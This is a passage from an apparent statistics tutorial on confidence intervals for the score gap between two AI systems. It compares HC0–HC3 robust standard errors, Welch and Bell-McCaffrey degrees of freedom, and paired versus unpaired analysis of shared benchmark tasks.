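The largest standard error is only 11% above the smallest. For two equal groups with $m$ tasks each, the HC3 standard error is always $m/(m-1)$ times the HC0 one, so the difference would be 25% with five tasks per system and 3% with thirty. All three intervals include zero by a wide margin. Treating the scores as separate groups changes the standard error far more than the choice of version does, since the ten paired differences give a standard error of 6.0.

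Similarly, in larger regressions, switching from the ordinary formula to a robust one can matter more than the choice among robust ones. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* includes a regression of international aid on population and other variables. The t statistic for population, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, falls from 8.25 with the ordinary formula to 4.46 with HC0 and 4.14 with HC3. Most of the drop from the ordinary formula to HC0 disappears when Ding replaces aid with its logarithm, which suggests that the straight line fitted the original data badly. A comparison of two groups can't have that problem, because a line can always pass through two means.

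### Is the upward bias of HC3 an advantage?

Several statisticians recommend HC3 even though it overestimates the variance on average. MacKinnon and White, in *Some Heteroskedasticity Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimators with Improved Finite Sample Properties* (1985), found in simulations that the jackknife version performed best in small samples. Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, shows theoretically that if the regression model is correct, a jackknife variance of this kind is never too low on average, whatever the pattern of error variances. In the worst case, HC0 and HC1 miss nearly all of the true variance.

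The simulations are weaker evidence for a comparison of two equal groups. *Heteroskedasticity robust standard errors*, a post on Stata's blog, cites a 1991 study in which Chesher and Austin found that MacKinnon and White's simulated data contained a point of moderate leverage. Once they removed it, tests based on any of the robust estimates performed well. Two groups of ten have no such point, since every observation has a leverage of 0.1.

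HC3 also partly makes up for a multiplier that is too small. In the ten-task example, it widens the HC2 interval by 5%. Keeping HC2 and replacing 1.96 with the t value for twenty scores in two groups, about 2.10, would widen it by 7%. The two intervals are almost the same, but the t value accounts for estimating the variance from few scores, while HC3 overstates the variance. For equal groups, HC2 with a t multiplier is therefore easier to justify. Using both HC3 and a t multiplier makes the interval slightly wider than necessary, which is a minor fault in a small evaluation.

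Some later versions enlarge residuals even more where leverage is high. HC4, from 2004, raises $1-h_i$ to a power that grows with the observation's leverage relative to the average. When all leverages are equal, the power is one, so HC4 is identical to HC2 for two groups of equal size.

### Neyman's argument from random assignment

So far the errors have been random draws, as if each task came from a large population. Neyman derived the HC2 formula differently in a 1923 paper on crop trials, which Dabrowska and Speed translated from Polish in 1990 as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman treated the yields as fixed numbers and only the assignment of varieties to plots as random.

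Neyman imagined an urn for each crop variety, with one ball per plot showing the yield that variety would produce there. When the experimenter draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot are removed from the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety. The experimenter then compares the average yields on the balls drawn from each urn.

In modern notation, suppose that $n$ units take part in a trial, and that $n_1$ of them, chosen at random, receive the treatment while $n_0$ do not. The difference between the group means then has this variance over all possible assignments:

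$$\text{Var} = \frac{S_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{S_0^2}{n_0} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{n}$$

$S_1^2$ is the variance of the outcomes that all $n$ units would have with the treatment, and $S_0^2$ is the variance of those they would have without it. $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the treatment's effect across units. The experimenter can estimate $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ from the two groups, but not $S_\tau^2$, because no unit appears under both conditions. Neyman's solution is to leave out the $S_\tau^2$ term. Since a variance can't be negative, the resulting estimate is right on average if the treatment has the same effect on every unit, and too large on average otherwise.

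The remaining expression is the sum of the two sample variances, each divided by its group size, which is HC2. Samii and Aronow (2012) proved this equivalence in *On equivalencies between design-based and regression-based variance estimators for randomized experiments*. A trial statistician can therefore use HC2 without relying on the regression's assumptions about errors, because random assignment is enough to justify the variance. Neyman similarly argued against the agricultural literature of the time, which held that probability theory applied to field trials only if yields were normally distributed.

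The overestimate can be large. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding simulates trials with 60 treated and 40 untreated units, and the average estimated variance is 0.036 in every scenario. The true variance is also 0.036 if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, but it is only 0.007 if the units with the best outcomes under one condition have the worst under the other. Neyman suspected that agronomists had often dismissed real differences between varieties as chance because their formula overestimated the variance. Ding notes a more serious risk in medicine, where researchers may miss a drug's side effects because the interval is too wide.

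For systems A and B, the term that Neyman could not estimate is known, because the table lists both systems' scores on every task. Suppose that an evaluator had assigned five of the ten tasks to A at random and the other five to B. There are 252 ways to do this. Over all of them, with the scores in the table held fixed, the measured gap would have a variance of:

$$\frac{740}{5} + \frac{690}{5} - \frac{361}{10} = 249.9$$

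The true standard error would be 15.8 points. Neyman's formula leaves out the subtraction and gives an average variance of 286, or a standard error of about 16.9, so the interval would be about 7% too wide.

That excess exists only if the evaluator wants to know the average gap on exactly these ten tasks. If the ten are a random draw from a wider population, the variance contains no third term, and 286 is right on average. Neither argument covers an evaluator who picks tasks for each system by hand, or two companies that report results on tasks they chose themselves. The formula still produces a standard error in these cases, but one system may have had easier tasks, and no variance estimate can correct for that.

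### Where the versions came from and which one software uses

Friedhelm Eicker and Peter Huber worked out the basis of HC0 in the 1960s. White brought it to economists in his 1980 paper, which MacKinnon believes is the most cited in economics. David Hinkley had suggested the HC1 factor in 1977. MacKinnon and White introduced HC2 and HC3 in 1985, and their HC2 drew on 1975 work by Horn, Horn and Duncan.

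The HC3 that software computes today is a simplified version of the 1985 jackknife formula, which also subtracts a small term and multiplies the result by $(N-1)/N$. Davidson and MacKinnon dropped both steps in a 1993 textbook, "perhaps somewhat cavalierly", as MacKinnon later put it. In a comparison of two means, the subtracted term is zero, so the two versions differ only by the factor $(N-1)/N$. The 1985 formula would give the ten-task example a standard error of 12.29 instead of 12.61.

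Statistical packages default to different versions. Stata's robust option multiplies the squared residuals by $N/(N-k)$, which makes it HC1. In R, the package "sandwich" defaults to HC3, the first choice listed in R Documentation's *Heteroscedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, while "estimatr" defaults to HC2. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) uses estimatr in its guidance on standard errors for randomised trials.

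A paper that reports "robust standard errors" without naming the version may mean HC1, HC2 or HC3, which are the defaults in Stata, estimatr and sandwich, respectively. With ten tasks for each system, Stata and estimatr would both report a standard error of 11.96, and sandwich would report 12.61. With three tasks for one system and 27 for the other, the estimated variance would average 75% of the true value in Stata, 100% in estimatr and 145% in sandwich.

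If a system is tested on only one task, that observation has a leverage of 1, so HC2 and HC3 require division by zero. Hansen warns that Stata 18 still reports a standard error, because it gives such observations a weight of zero. The result looks like any other standard error, but it leaves out the uncertainty about that system's mean.

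## Welch's degrees of freedom and their record in small trials

The HC2 estimate is right on average, but with few tasks it may be far too low in a single study, so the multiplier has to allow for this. Gosset's t-distribution does so exactly for one sample of normal observations. There is no exact equivalent for two groups with separate variances, so most statistical software uses an approximation that B. L. Welch developed in the 1930s and 1940s.

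The approximation is meant for independent groups. The twenty scores of systems A and B therefore again count as results on twenty different tasks.

### The Behrens–Fisher problem

Suppose the scores of two systems each follow a normal distribution with its own unknown mean and variance. The Behrens–Fisher problem is to find an interval for the difference between the means without assuming that the variances are equal. Walter-Ulrich Behrens published on it in 1929, and Ronald Fisher proposed a solution in 1935.

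The usual starting point is the error of the measured gap divided by the HC2 standard error:

$$T = \frac{(\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B) - \text{true gap}}{\sqrt{s_A^2/N_A + s_B^2/N_B}}$$

To build an exact 95% interval, the evaluator needs the cutoff that $|T|$ stays below in 95% of studies. *Revisiting the Behrens–Fisher Problem* (Wang and Liu, 2026) explains that this cutoff depends on the ratio of the two true variances. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from system A's mean, $T$ behaves like Gosset's ratio for A's scores alone, with $N_A-1$ degrees of freedom. If the systems have equal variances and equal numbers of tasks, $T$ has $N-2$ degrees of freedom, where $N$ is the total number of tasks.

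With 10 tasks per system, the degrees of freedom can range from 9 to 18, so the correct multiplier varies only slightly, from 2.26 down to 2.10. With 3 tasks for one system and 27 for the other, the degrees of freedom can range from 2 to 28, and the multiplier from 4.30 down to 2.05.

Regression software usually uses $N-2$ degrees of freedom regardless of group sizes. Imbens and Kolesár show why this fails for groups of 3 and 27 tasks. The mean of the 27 scores is fairly precise, so most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the group of three, which has only two degrees of freedom.

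Fisher's solution attached probabilities to the true gap without a prior distribution, and other statisticians soon disputed its coverage. P. L. Hsu showed in 1938 that the smaller group size minus one is always a safe number of degrees of freedom for normal data. Wang and Liu prove that no fixed multiplier smaller than the one this choice gives can guarantee 95% coverage for every ratio of variances. Charles Stein found an exact method in 1945, but it requires sampling in two stages, and the variances from the first stage determine how many observations to collect in the second. An evaluator could use Stein's method only if they can still add tasks to the benchmark.

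### Matching the mean and the variance

Welch's approach is to keep the t-distribution and find the number of degrees of freedom that fits best. It relies on the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of the squares of $K$ independent standard normal variables and has a mean of $K$ and a variance of $2K$.

For normal scores, $(N_A-1)s_A^2/\sigma_A^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $N_A-1$ degrees of freedom, and Gosset's result depends on this fact. The HC2 variance is a weighted sum of two such quantities, one for each system, and a weighted sum of chi-squared variables is generally not chi-squared. Welch approximated the sum by a scaled chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom, choosing $K$ so that the mean and variance match. F. E. Satterthwaite described the general version of this approximation in 1946, so many textbooks use both names.

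Let $a = \sigma_A^2/N_A$ and $b = \sigma_B^2/N_B$ be the true variances of the two means, so the gap has variance $V = a + b$. Let $\hat V$ be the HC2 estimate of $V$. Welch's method chooses $K$ so that $K\hat V/V$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom.

The mean needs no work. Since HC2 is unbiased, $K\hat V/V$ has a mean of $K$ for any choice of $K$. For the variance, the chi-squared result for each system gives:

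$$\text{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{2a^2}{N_A-1} + \frac{2b^2}{N_B-1}$$

The variance of $K\hat V/V$ is $K^2\,\text{Var}(\hat V)/V^2$, and it has to equal $2K$. Solving for $K$ gives:

$$K = \frac{2V^2}{\text{Var}(\hat V)} = \frac{(a+b)^2}{\dfrac{a^2}{N_A-1} + \dfrac{b^2}{N_B-1}}$$

The evaluator replaces the true variances with the sample variances $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$. The resulting degrees of freedom are rarely a whole number, which doesn't matter because t-distributions are also defined for fractional values.

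The limits of $K$ are easier to see in terms of $q$, the share of the gap's variance that comes from system A's mean:

$$\frac{1}{K} = \frac{q^2}{N_A-1} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{N_B-1}$$

$K$ equals $N_A-1$ when $q$ is 1 and $N_B-1$ when $q$ is 0. The smaller of these is the minimum of $K$ and also Hsu's safe choice. $K$ reaches its maximum, $N-2$, when each system's share of the variance is proportional to its group size minus one.

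For the ten-task dataset, $a$ is estimated as 740/10, or 74, and $b$ as 690/10, or 69:

$$K = \frac{143^2}{74^2/9 + 69^2/9} \approx 18.0$$

The multiplier is 2.101 and the HC2 standard error is 11.96 points. The three ways of choosing a multiplier give these intervals for the 13-point gap:

| Method | Multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal margin | 1.960 | -10.4 to 36.4 |
| Welch, 18.0 degrees of freedom | 2.101 | -12.1 to 38.1 |
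| Hsu, 9 degrees of freedom | 2.262 | -14.1 to 40.1 |

Hsu's interval is 8% wider than Welch's but has almost no extra coverage. Wang and Liu simulated two million normal datasets at each of many variance ratios. The Welch interval's lowest coverage was 94.9% with 10 observations in each group, 94.8% with groups of 8 and 20, and 94.4% with groups of 5 and 15. If scores are normal and each system has at least five tasks, an evaluator has little reason to use a more cautious interval than Welch's.

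### A number fixed by the design

Welch's degrees of freedom are an estimate, which can be poor when one group has very few tasks. Suppose system A attempts 3 tasks, system B attempts 27, and both systems' scores have a true variance of 400. The true standard error of the gap is then 12.2 points, and Welch's formula gives 2.5 degrees of freedom using the true variances.

In about one study in ten, A's three scores happen to be so close together that their sample variance is 40 or less. At a variance of 40, the estimated standard error falls to 5.3 points, and the estimated degrees of freedom rise to 8.1 because most of the variance now seems to come from the larger group. The multiplier therefore shrinks when the standard error is already too small. The resulting interval extends 12.2 points on each side of the measured gap and contains the true gap only 68% of the time.

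Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed an alternative in 2002, in an article on regressions with survey data. They calculate the degrees of freedom as if all errors had the same variance. That variance then cancels out of Welch's formula, which leaves only the group sizes:

$$K_{BM} = \frac{(N_A+N_B)^2}{\dfrac{N_B^2}{N_A-1} + \dfrac{N_A^2}{N_B-1}}$$

The standard error is still HC2, with a separate variance for each system, so the assumption of equal variances affects only the multiplier. For 3 and 27 tasks, $K_{BM}$ is 2.5 and the multiplier is about 3.6, whatever the scores are. In the unlucky study above, the interval would extend 19 points on each side and contain the true gap 88% of the time.

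For two groups of equal size, $K_{BM}$ is always $N-2$. On the ten-task dataset it is exactly 18, so the Bell-McCaffrey and Welch intervals are the same to one decimal place.

The drawback is that the variances may not be equal. If the larger group has much more variable scores, the true number of degrees of freedom is higher than $K_{BM}$, and the interval is wider than it needs to be. If the smaller group is more variable, $K_{BM}$ is too high, but only slightly when the group sizes are very uneven. With 3 and 27 tasks, it exceeds the true number by at most 0.5, because the true number is never below 2.

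### Three observations against twenty-seven

Imbens and Kolesár tested these methods on a design from an econometrics textbook by Angrist and Pischke, with 3 treated and 27 untreated units. The true difference was zero. The errors had a standard deviation of 1 for treated units and between 0.5 and 2 for untreated units, varying across settings. For most methods, they generated a million datasets per setting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, in per cent, for normal errors.

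| Standard deviation in the group of 27 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.18 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, $N-2$ | 74.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| HC0, 1.96 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| HC2, 1.96 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| HC2, $N-2$ | 83.8 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 91.0 |
| HC3, 1.96 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 92.4 |
| HC2, Welch | 93.1 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
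| HC2, Bell-McCaffrey | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| HC2, Welch with true variances | 96.1 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 |

When the three treated units vary twice as much as the others, intervals using HC0 and 1.96 miss the true difference in almost a quarter of studies. Using HC2, which removes the bias of HC0, raises coverage from 76.8% to 82.5%. Replacing 1.96 with the Bell-McCaffrey multiplier adds another 12 points, about twice the gain from removing the bias. HC3 provides only part of the extra width needed.

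The ideal number of degrees of freedom in that setting is 2.1, which gives a multiplier of 4.11, but Welch's estimate averages 2.8. The average estimate is above the ideal in every column, and in the last column it is 8.6 when the ideal is 4.1. This happens because some small samples have variances that are too low by chance, and it explains why Welch intervals cover 92% to 94% instead of 95%.

The last row of the table is about two points too high, even though it uses the true variances, because matching two moments doesn't determine the whole shape of a distribution. The 27 untreated units contribute a small but stable part of the variance estimate, so the estimate can't come as close to zero as a chi-squared variable with 2 or 3 degrees of freedom can. The t-distribution therefore allows for near-zero estimates that don't occur.

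Bell-McCaffrey intervals also vary less in width than Welch intervals. With equal variances, their median width is slightly larger (3.7 versus 3.5), but the widest 5% exceed 6.5, compared with 7.1 for Welch. They do worst in the last column, where the larger group is twice as variable. Their median width there is about 40% greater than Welch's, and their 99% coverage is higher than intended. An evaluator with good reason to expect that pattern would do better with Welch.

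The ordinary formula is exact when the variances are equal, but its coverage drops to 74.5% when the smaller group is more variable. Equal variances are hard to assume for AI systems, because a system that scores close to 100 on most tasks has less room to vary than one that scores around 50.

Imbens and Kolesár repeated the exercise with log-normal errors, which have a long tail on the right. The same intervals did considerably worse in most settings:

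| Standard deviation in the group of 27 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.18 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC0, 1.96 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| HC2, 1.96 | 71.3 | 77.2 | 80.2 | 83.7 | 93.3 |
| HC2, Welch | 79.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| HC2, Bell-McCaffrey | 87.2 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 99.7 |

Three draws from a long-tailed distribution usually include none of the rare large values, so their sample variance is usually too low. Welch's degrees of freedom are then too high, averaging 4.9 in the first column instead of 2.1. The Bell-McCaffrey degrees of freedom stay at 2.5 and give better coverage in four of the five columns, while Welch's coverage is closer to 95% in the fifth. Neither method corrects for skewness, and 87.2% coverage is still poor for a nominal 95% interval.

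A version of the wild bootstrap, which creates new datasets by randomly flipping the signs of residuals, was the only method to reach 95% coverage in the first column. It covered 95.2% there and at least 99% in the other columns. With normal errors it was less reliable, covering 90% in the first column and 99.9% in the last, where its median interval was about 45% wider than the Bell-McCaffrey interval.

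With 15 units in each group and normal errors, the differences almost disappear. HC0 with 1.96 covers about 93%, HC2 with 1.96 about 94%, and both Welch and Bell-McCaffrey between 94.7% and 95.1%. The total is still 30 units, so the failures in the first table come from how the design divides them between the groups.

### More tasks for the wrong system

Adding observations to the larger group doesn't help, and can make the usual intervals worse. Hansen (2017), in *The Exact Distribution of the t-Ratio with Robust and Clustered Standard Errors*, kept three treated units and increased the number of untreated ones. The table shows how often a 5% test wrongly found a difference when its multipliers came from the t-distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom.

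| Total observations | HC0 | HC1 | HC2 | HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 23% | 22% | 17% | 13% |
| 500 | 24% | 24% | 18% | 14% |

As the larger group grows, its mean becomes so precise that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three treated units, so the true degrees of freedom fall towards 2. Meanwhile $N-2$ rises from 28 to 498, so the multiplier falls from 2.05 to 1.96. Even HC3, which overestimates the variance on average, gives false positives at two to three times the stated rate.

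With the Bell-McCaffrey multiplier, the HC2 test had false-positive rates of 3% to 5% in the same design with 50, 100 and 500 observations. Hansen also derived the exact distribution of the ratio for normal errors with equal variances. Using this distribution brought the false-positive rate to 5% when those assumptions held, but the rate for HC2 rose to 7% with 50 observations and a more variable treated group.

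An uneven split makes a valid interval wider. In the next table, both systems' scores have the same standard deviation, though the evaluator doesn't assume so. The last column is the Bell-McCaffrey multiplier times the true standard error of the gap, in units of that standard deviation.

| Tasks per system | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
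| 5 and 5 | 8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 and 15 | 28 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 and 27 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 and 97 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Testing each system on 5 tasks gives a much narrower interval than testing one on 3 tasks and the other on 97. If the first system stays at 3 tasks, raising the second from 3 to 27 barely changes the width, and raising it further to 97 makes the interval slightly wider. In Hansen's simulations, the median length of the Bell-McCaffrey interval for HC2 likewise rose from 3.7 to 4.1 as the total grew from 50 observations to 500.

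An evaluator who has run an expensive new agent on only three tasks should therefore spend any remaining budget on running it on more tasks. Extra results for the older, cheaper agent add almost no precision. The Welch and Bell-McCaffrey corrections adjust the interval for an uneven split, but they can't recover the precision lost to it.

### Trials and regressions with more variables

Trials often record each patient's condition before treatment, and analysts adjust for it in a regression. *The Behrens-Fisher Problem with Covariates and Baseline Adjustments* (2018) extends Welch's method to this case. The large-sample version of the test produces too many false positives when samples are small, and matching the mean and variance again gives a formula much like Welch's. *Design-Based RCT Estimators and Central Limit Theorems* (2023) studies treatment effects within subgroups of a trial. Its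 intervals contained the true effect slightly more often than the nominal rate even before the Bell-McCaffrey correction, which raised coverage a little further.

Simulations with one or two invented designs can't show how often such problems occur in real research. In *From Replications to Revelations*, Kranz examined the code behind articles in leading economics journals and found 40,571 regression commands with heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, 98.1% of which used HC1, the default in Stata.

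Kranz then reran 608 published regressions, each with at most 1,000 observations, to compare HC1 with HC3. Among results with a p-value between 4% and 5% under HC1, fewer than one in ten stayed significant at the 5% level under HC3. HC3 may be too cautious, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Kranz simulated new outcomes for the same regressions, keeping the original explanatory variables and drawing normal errors with unequal variances modelled on the original data. Kranz tested 3,280 coefficients on 10,000 simulated datasets each. The true coefficients were all zero, so a correct test at the 5% level would reject 5% of the time. The next table shows the average excess of the rejection rate over 5% for regressions in which no observation had a leverage of 1.

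| Method | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| HC1, default degrees of freedom | 1.62 |
| HC2, default degrees of freedom | 1.05 |
| HC3, default degrees of freedom | 0.22 |
| HC2, Bell-McCaffrey | 0.12 |
| Hansen's jackknife with adjusted degrees of freedom | 0.06 |

Simulation noise alone would produce an excess of about 0.09 points, so the last two methods have essentially no problem on average. Across all the regressions, HC1 and HC2 with default degrees of freedom exceeded the nominal rejection rate by more than the ordinary formula did, even though the errors had unequal variances. A researcher with a small sample may choose the "robust" option to be cautious and get more false positives than the ordinary formula would give.

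For a few coefficients, HC1 rejected a true null hypothesis more than half the time, which the averages don't show. Sample size predicted these cases poorly. A better predictor was how much the estimate depended on a few observations, which Kranz measures as an effective sample size. For a comparison of two means, this is 20 when each group has ten observations, but only 3.7 when the groups have 3 and 27. Kranz proposes using the effective sample size minus one as the degrees of freedom. Combined with HC2, this performed about as well as Hansen's method.

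Bell-McCaffrey failed badly in 31 of the 3,280 cases, with an average excess of 21 points. In all 31, the coefficient depended directly on an observation with a leverage of 1, such as the only score of a system tested on a single task, and the variance estimate left out that observation's uncertainty. Hansen's jackknife was conservative in these cases, with almost no excess.

### Hansen's case for the jackknife

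In the *Review of Economic Studies* article on jackknife standard errors, Hansen proves that HC1 and HC2 intervals have a worst-case coverage of zero, even with normal errors. In some regressions they almost never contain the true value, and no fixed multiplier on the standard error prevents this. The worst cases occur when one observation almost completely determines the coefficient, though for HC2 the error variances must also be unequal.

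For the jackknife, the worst case with normal errors is the Cauchy distribution, which is a t-distribution with one degree of freedom. An interval of 1.96 jackknife standard errors on each side therefore has at least 70% coverage. To guarantee 95%, the multiplier would have to be 12.7, which Hansen considers too cautious for practical use.

This argument is weaker for a plain comparison of two systems. In that case HC2 is unbiased as long as each system has at least two tasks, and Hsu's 1938 result implies that HC2 intervals with a 1.96 multiplier have the same 70% minimum coverage. The jackknife has a clear advantage when a regression includes many other variables, or when one system has attempted only one task.

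As a default, Hansen proposes dividing the jackknife standard error by a factor that removes its expected upward bias under equal variances, then replacing 1.96 with a t multiplier whose degrees of freedom come from Satterthwaite's method. Stata has offered this option since version 19.5.

For two groups of equal size, the result is identical to the Bell-McCaffrey interval. On the ten-task dataset, the jackknife standard error is 12.61 points. Dividing it by the factor of 1.054 gives an adjusted standard error of 11.96, the same as HC2. With 18 degrees of freedom, the interval is again -12.1 to 38.1.

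## What changes when both systems attempt the same tasks

Systems A and B attempted the same ten tasks, but the Welch and Bell-McCaffrey intervals, both from -12.1 to 38.1, are calculated as if the twenty scores came from twenty different tasks. They leave out the difference between the two systems' scores on each task, which is information that a medical trial almost never has.

### One patient, one treatment

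In most trials each patient receives one treatment, so nobody sees how that patient would have done on the other. Trials of AI tools have the same limit when people do the work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. A programmer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again as if for the first time, so each task has only one completion time, either with AI or without it.

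*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that random assignment in this trial is enough to compare average times but doesn't reveal the effect on any single task. The public data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

An AI system can start every run without any memory of the last one, so an evaluator can give the same task to both systems. The table matches the scores by task, which shows that A beat B on seven of the ten tasks and that the standard error of the paired differences is 6.0 points. If the scores were in two unordered lists, the means would still be 58 and 45, and the score gap 13 points. But depending on how the scores were paired, A could have beaten B on anywhere from three to all ten tasks, and the standard error could be anywhere from 1.8 to 16.8 points.

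Neyman had to leave the variation of the effect from one unit to the next out of his variance formula. Even the paired table shows this variation imperfectly, because each difference also includes chance variation from two runs. If each system's runs on a task have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier illustration, chance alone gives each difference a standard deviation of 11.3 points. A difference of 8 or -2 on one task is then weak evidence about which system is better at that task.

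### How much pairing gains

Some tasks are easy for both systems and some are hard for both. Write $u_i$ for the amount by which task $i$ raises or lowers both scores, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the parts that affect only one system:

$$A_i = \mu_A + u_i + a_i \qquad\qquad B_i = \mu_B + u_i + b_i$$

Subtracting one score from the other removes $u_i$. If the three parts are uncorrelated and the tasks are independent, the mean of $n$ paired differences has this variance:

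$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}{n}$$

Adding the variances of the two separate means gives $(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2\sigma_u^2)/n$ instead. The extra term, $2\sigma_u^2/n$, counts task difficulty twice, although difficulty has no effect on the gap. Since $u_i$ is the only part that the two scores share, $\sigma_u^2$ equals their covariance, which is 534 in the ten-task dataset. The unpaired variance of 143.0 therefore exceeds the paired variance of 36.1 by $2 \times 534/10$, or about 107. The square roots of these two variances are the earlier standard errors of 12.0 and 6.0.

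The unpaired interval is too wide here, so it contains the true gap more often than it should and can miss real differences. With ten tasks like these, a true gap would have to be roughly 30 points for the Welch interval to detect it in 80% of studies, compared with 19 points for the paired t-interval. If the two systems had opposite strengths, the covariance between their scores would be negative and the unpaired interval would be too narrow.

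When both systems' scores have the same variance and correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table below applies the formula to the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic measured. (The correlations printed in Miller's paper belong to the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought.)

| Correlation | Paired standard error, as a share of the unpaired one | Separate tasks per system needed to match ten shared tasks |
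|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 55% | 33 |

At the lower end of the range, pairing helps as much as adding four tasks for each system, and at the upper end it helps as much as adding 23. In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of one half, to 1/12. The error carries over into the planning example, which gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a gap of 3 percentage points under the stated conditions. The correct number is 727.

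Luck in individual runs lowers the correlation between A's and B's scores, because A's luck is independent of B's. If runs scatter by 8 points, averaging over unlimited runs would raise the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.82.

The one drawback of pairing is that it leaves fewer degrees of freedom. Ten differences have nine, while two separate groups of ten scores can have up to 18, so the t multiplier rises from 2.10 to 2.26. With ten tasks and equal variances, the larger multiplier outweighs the smaller standard error only if the correlation between the two systems' scores is below about 0.14. With five tasks, the break-even correlation is 0.31, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. For systems A and B, pairing reduces the interval's half-width from 25.1 points to 13.6.

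### Little left for the robust corrections to do

The corrections for separate groups deal with two systems whose scores differ in spread. In a paired comparison, each difference combines one score from each system, so the differences form a single group. Welch's formula then gives $n-1$ degrees of freedom, because all of the variance comes from that group, and the Bell-McCaffrey formula gives the same number.

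The differences may still vary more on some tasks than on others. Suppose the difference on task $i$ has its own variance $\sigma_i^2$, but all the differences have the same expected value and are independent. The squared distances from their mean then have this expected sum:

$$E\left[\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

The ordinary formula divides the sum of squared deviations by $n(n-1)$, so its expected value is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/n^2$, which is the variance of the mean difference. The ordinary variance estimate is therefore right on average even when the variances are unequal, and a robust version can't improve on it. The multiplier can still be too small if a few tasks account for most of the variance.

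An analyst can get the robust versions from software by regressing the ten differences on a constant alone. Every difference has a leverage of 1/10. HC1 and HC2 both multiply the squared residuals by 10/9, so both equal the ordinary variance of 36.1. HC0 gives a standard error of 5.70 and HC3 gives 6.33, so even these two biased versions are within about 5% of the ordinary 6.01.

### The trap of one constant per task

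Many analysts don't calculate differences. They enter all twenty scores in a regression and add a separate constant for each task, which economists call a fixed effect:

$$Y_{is} = \alpha_i + \beta D_s + \varepsilon_{is}$$

Here $D_s$ is 1 for system A and 0 for system B, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the difficulty of task $i$. The slope is again 13 points. Including the $\alpha_i$ terms is a sensible way to model the pairing, but it changes the leverage of every score.

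Only two scores determine the constant for a task, so each of them has a leverage of 1/2 from that constant alone. The slope adds $1/(2n)$, since it depends equally on all $2n$ scores. The total is:

$$h = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2n} = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

With ten tasks, the leverage is 0.55, compared with 0.1 in the regression without task constants. The residuals shrink accordingly. On task 7, the difference between the systems was -17, which is 30 points below the mean difference. The regression splits these 30 points evenly and gives A a residual of -15 and B a residual of 15. The two squared residuals add up to 450, half of the 900 that the paired difference contributes to the ordinary formula. The same happens on every task, so HC0 is:

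$$V_{HC0} = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2 = \frac{3250}{200} = 16.25$$

The right value is 36.1. HC1 corrects the loss by multiplying by 20/9, because the regression has 20 scores and 11 coefficients. HC2 makes the same correction by dividing by $1-h$, or 0.45. HC3 divides by 0.45 twice and gives 80.2, more than double the right value. The table compares the standard errors from the three regressions.

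| Version | Twenty scores, no task constants | Twenty scores, one constant per task | Ten paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | 11.34 | 4.03 | 5.70 |
| HC1 | 11.96 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| HC2 | 11.96 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| HC3 | 12.61 | 8.96 | 6.33 |

In the middle column, the choice of robust standard error determines whether the interval includes zero. With a multiplier of 1.96, HC0 gives an interval from 5.1 to 20.9, and HC3 gives one from -4.6 to 30.6. If the differences are normal, these nominal 95% intervals contain the true gap about 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. The R package "sandwich" uses HC3 by default, which here gives a standard error 50% larger than the correct one.

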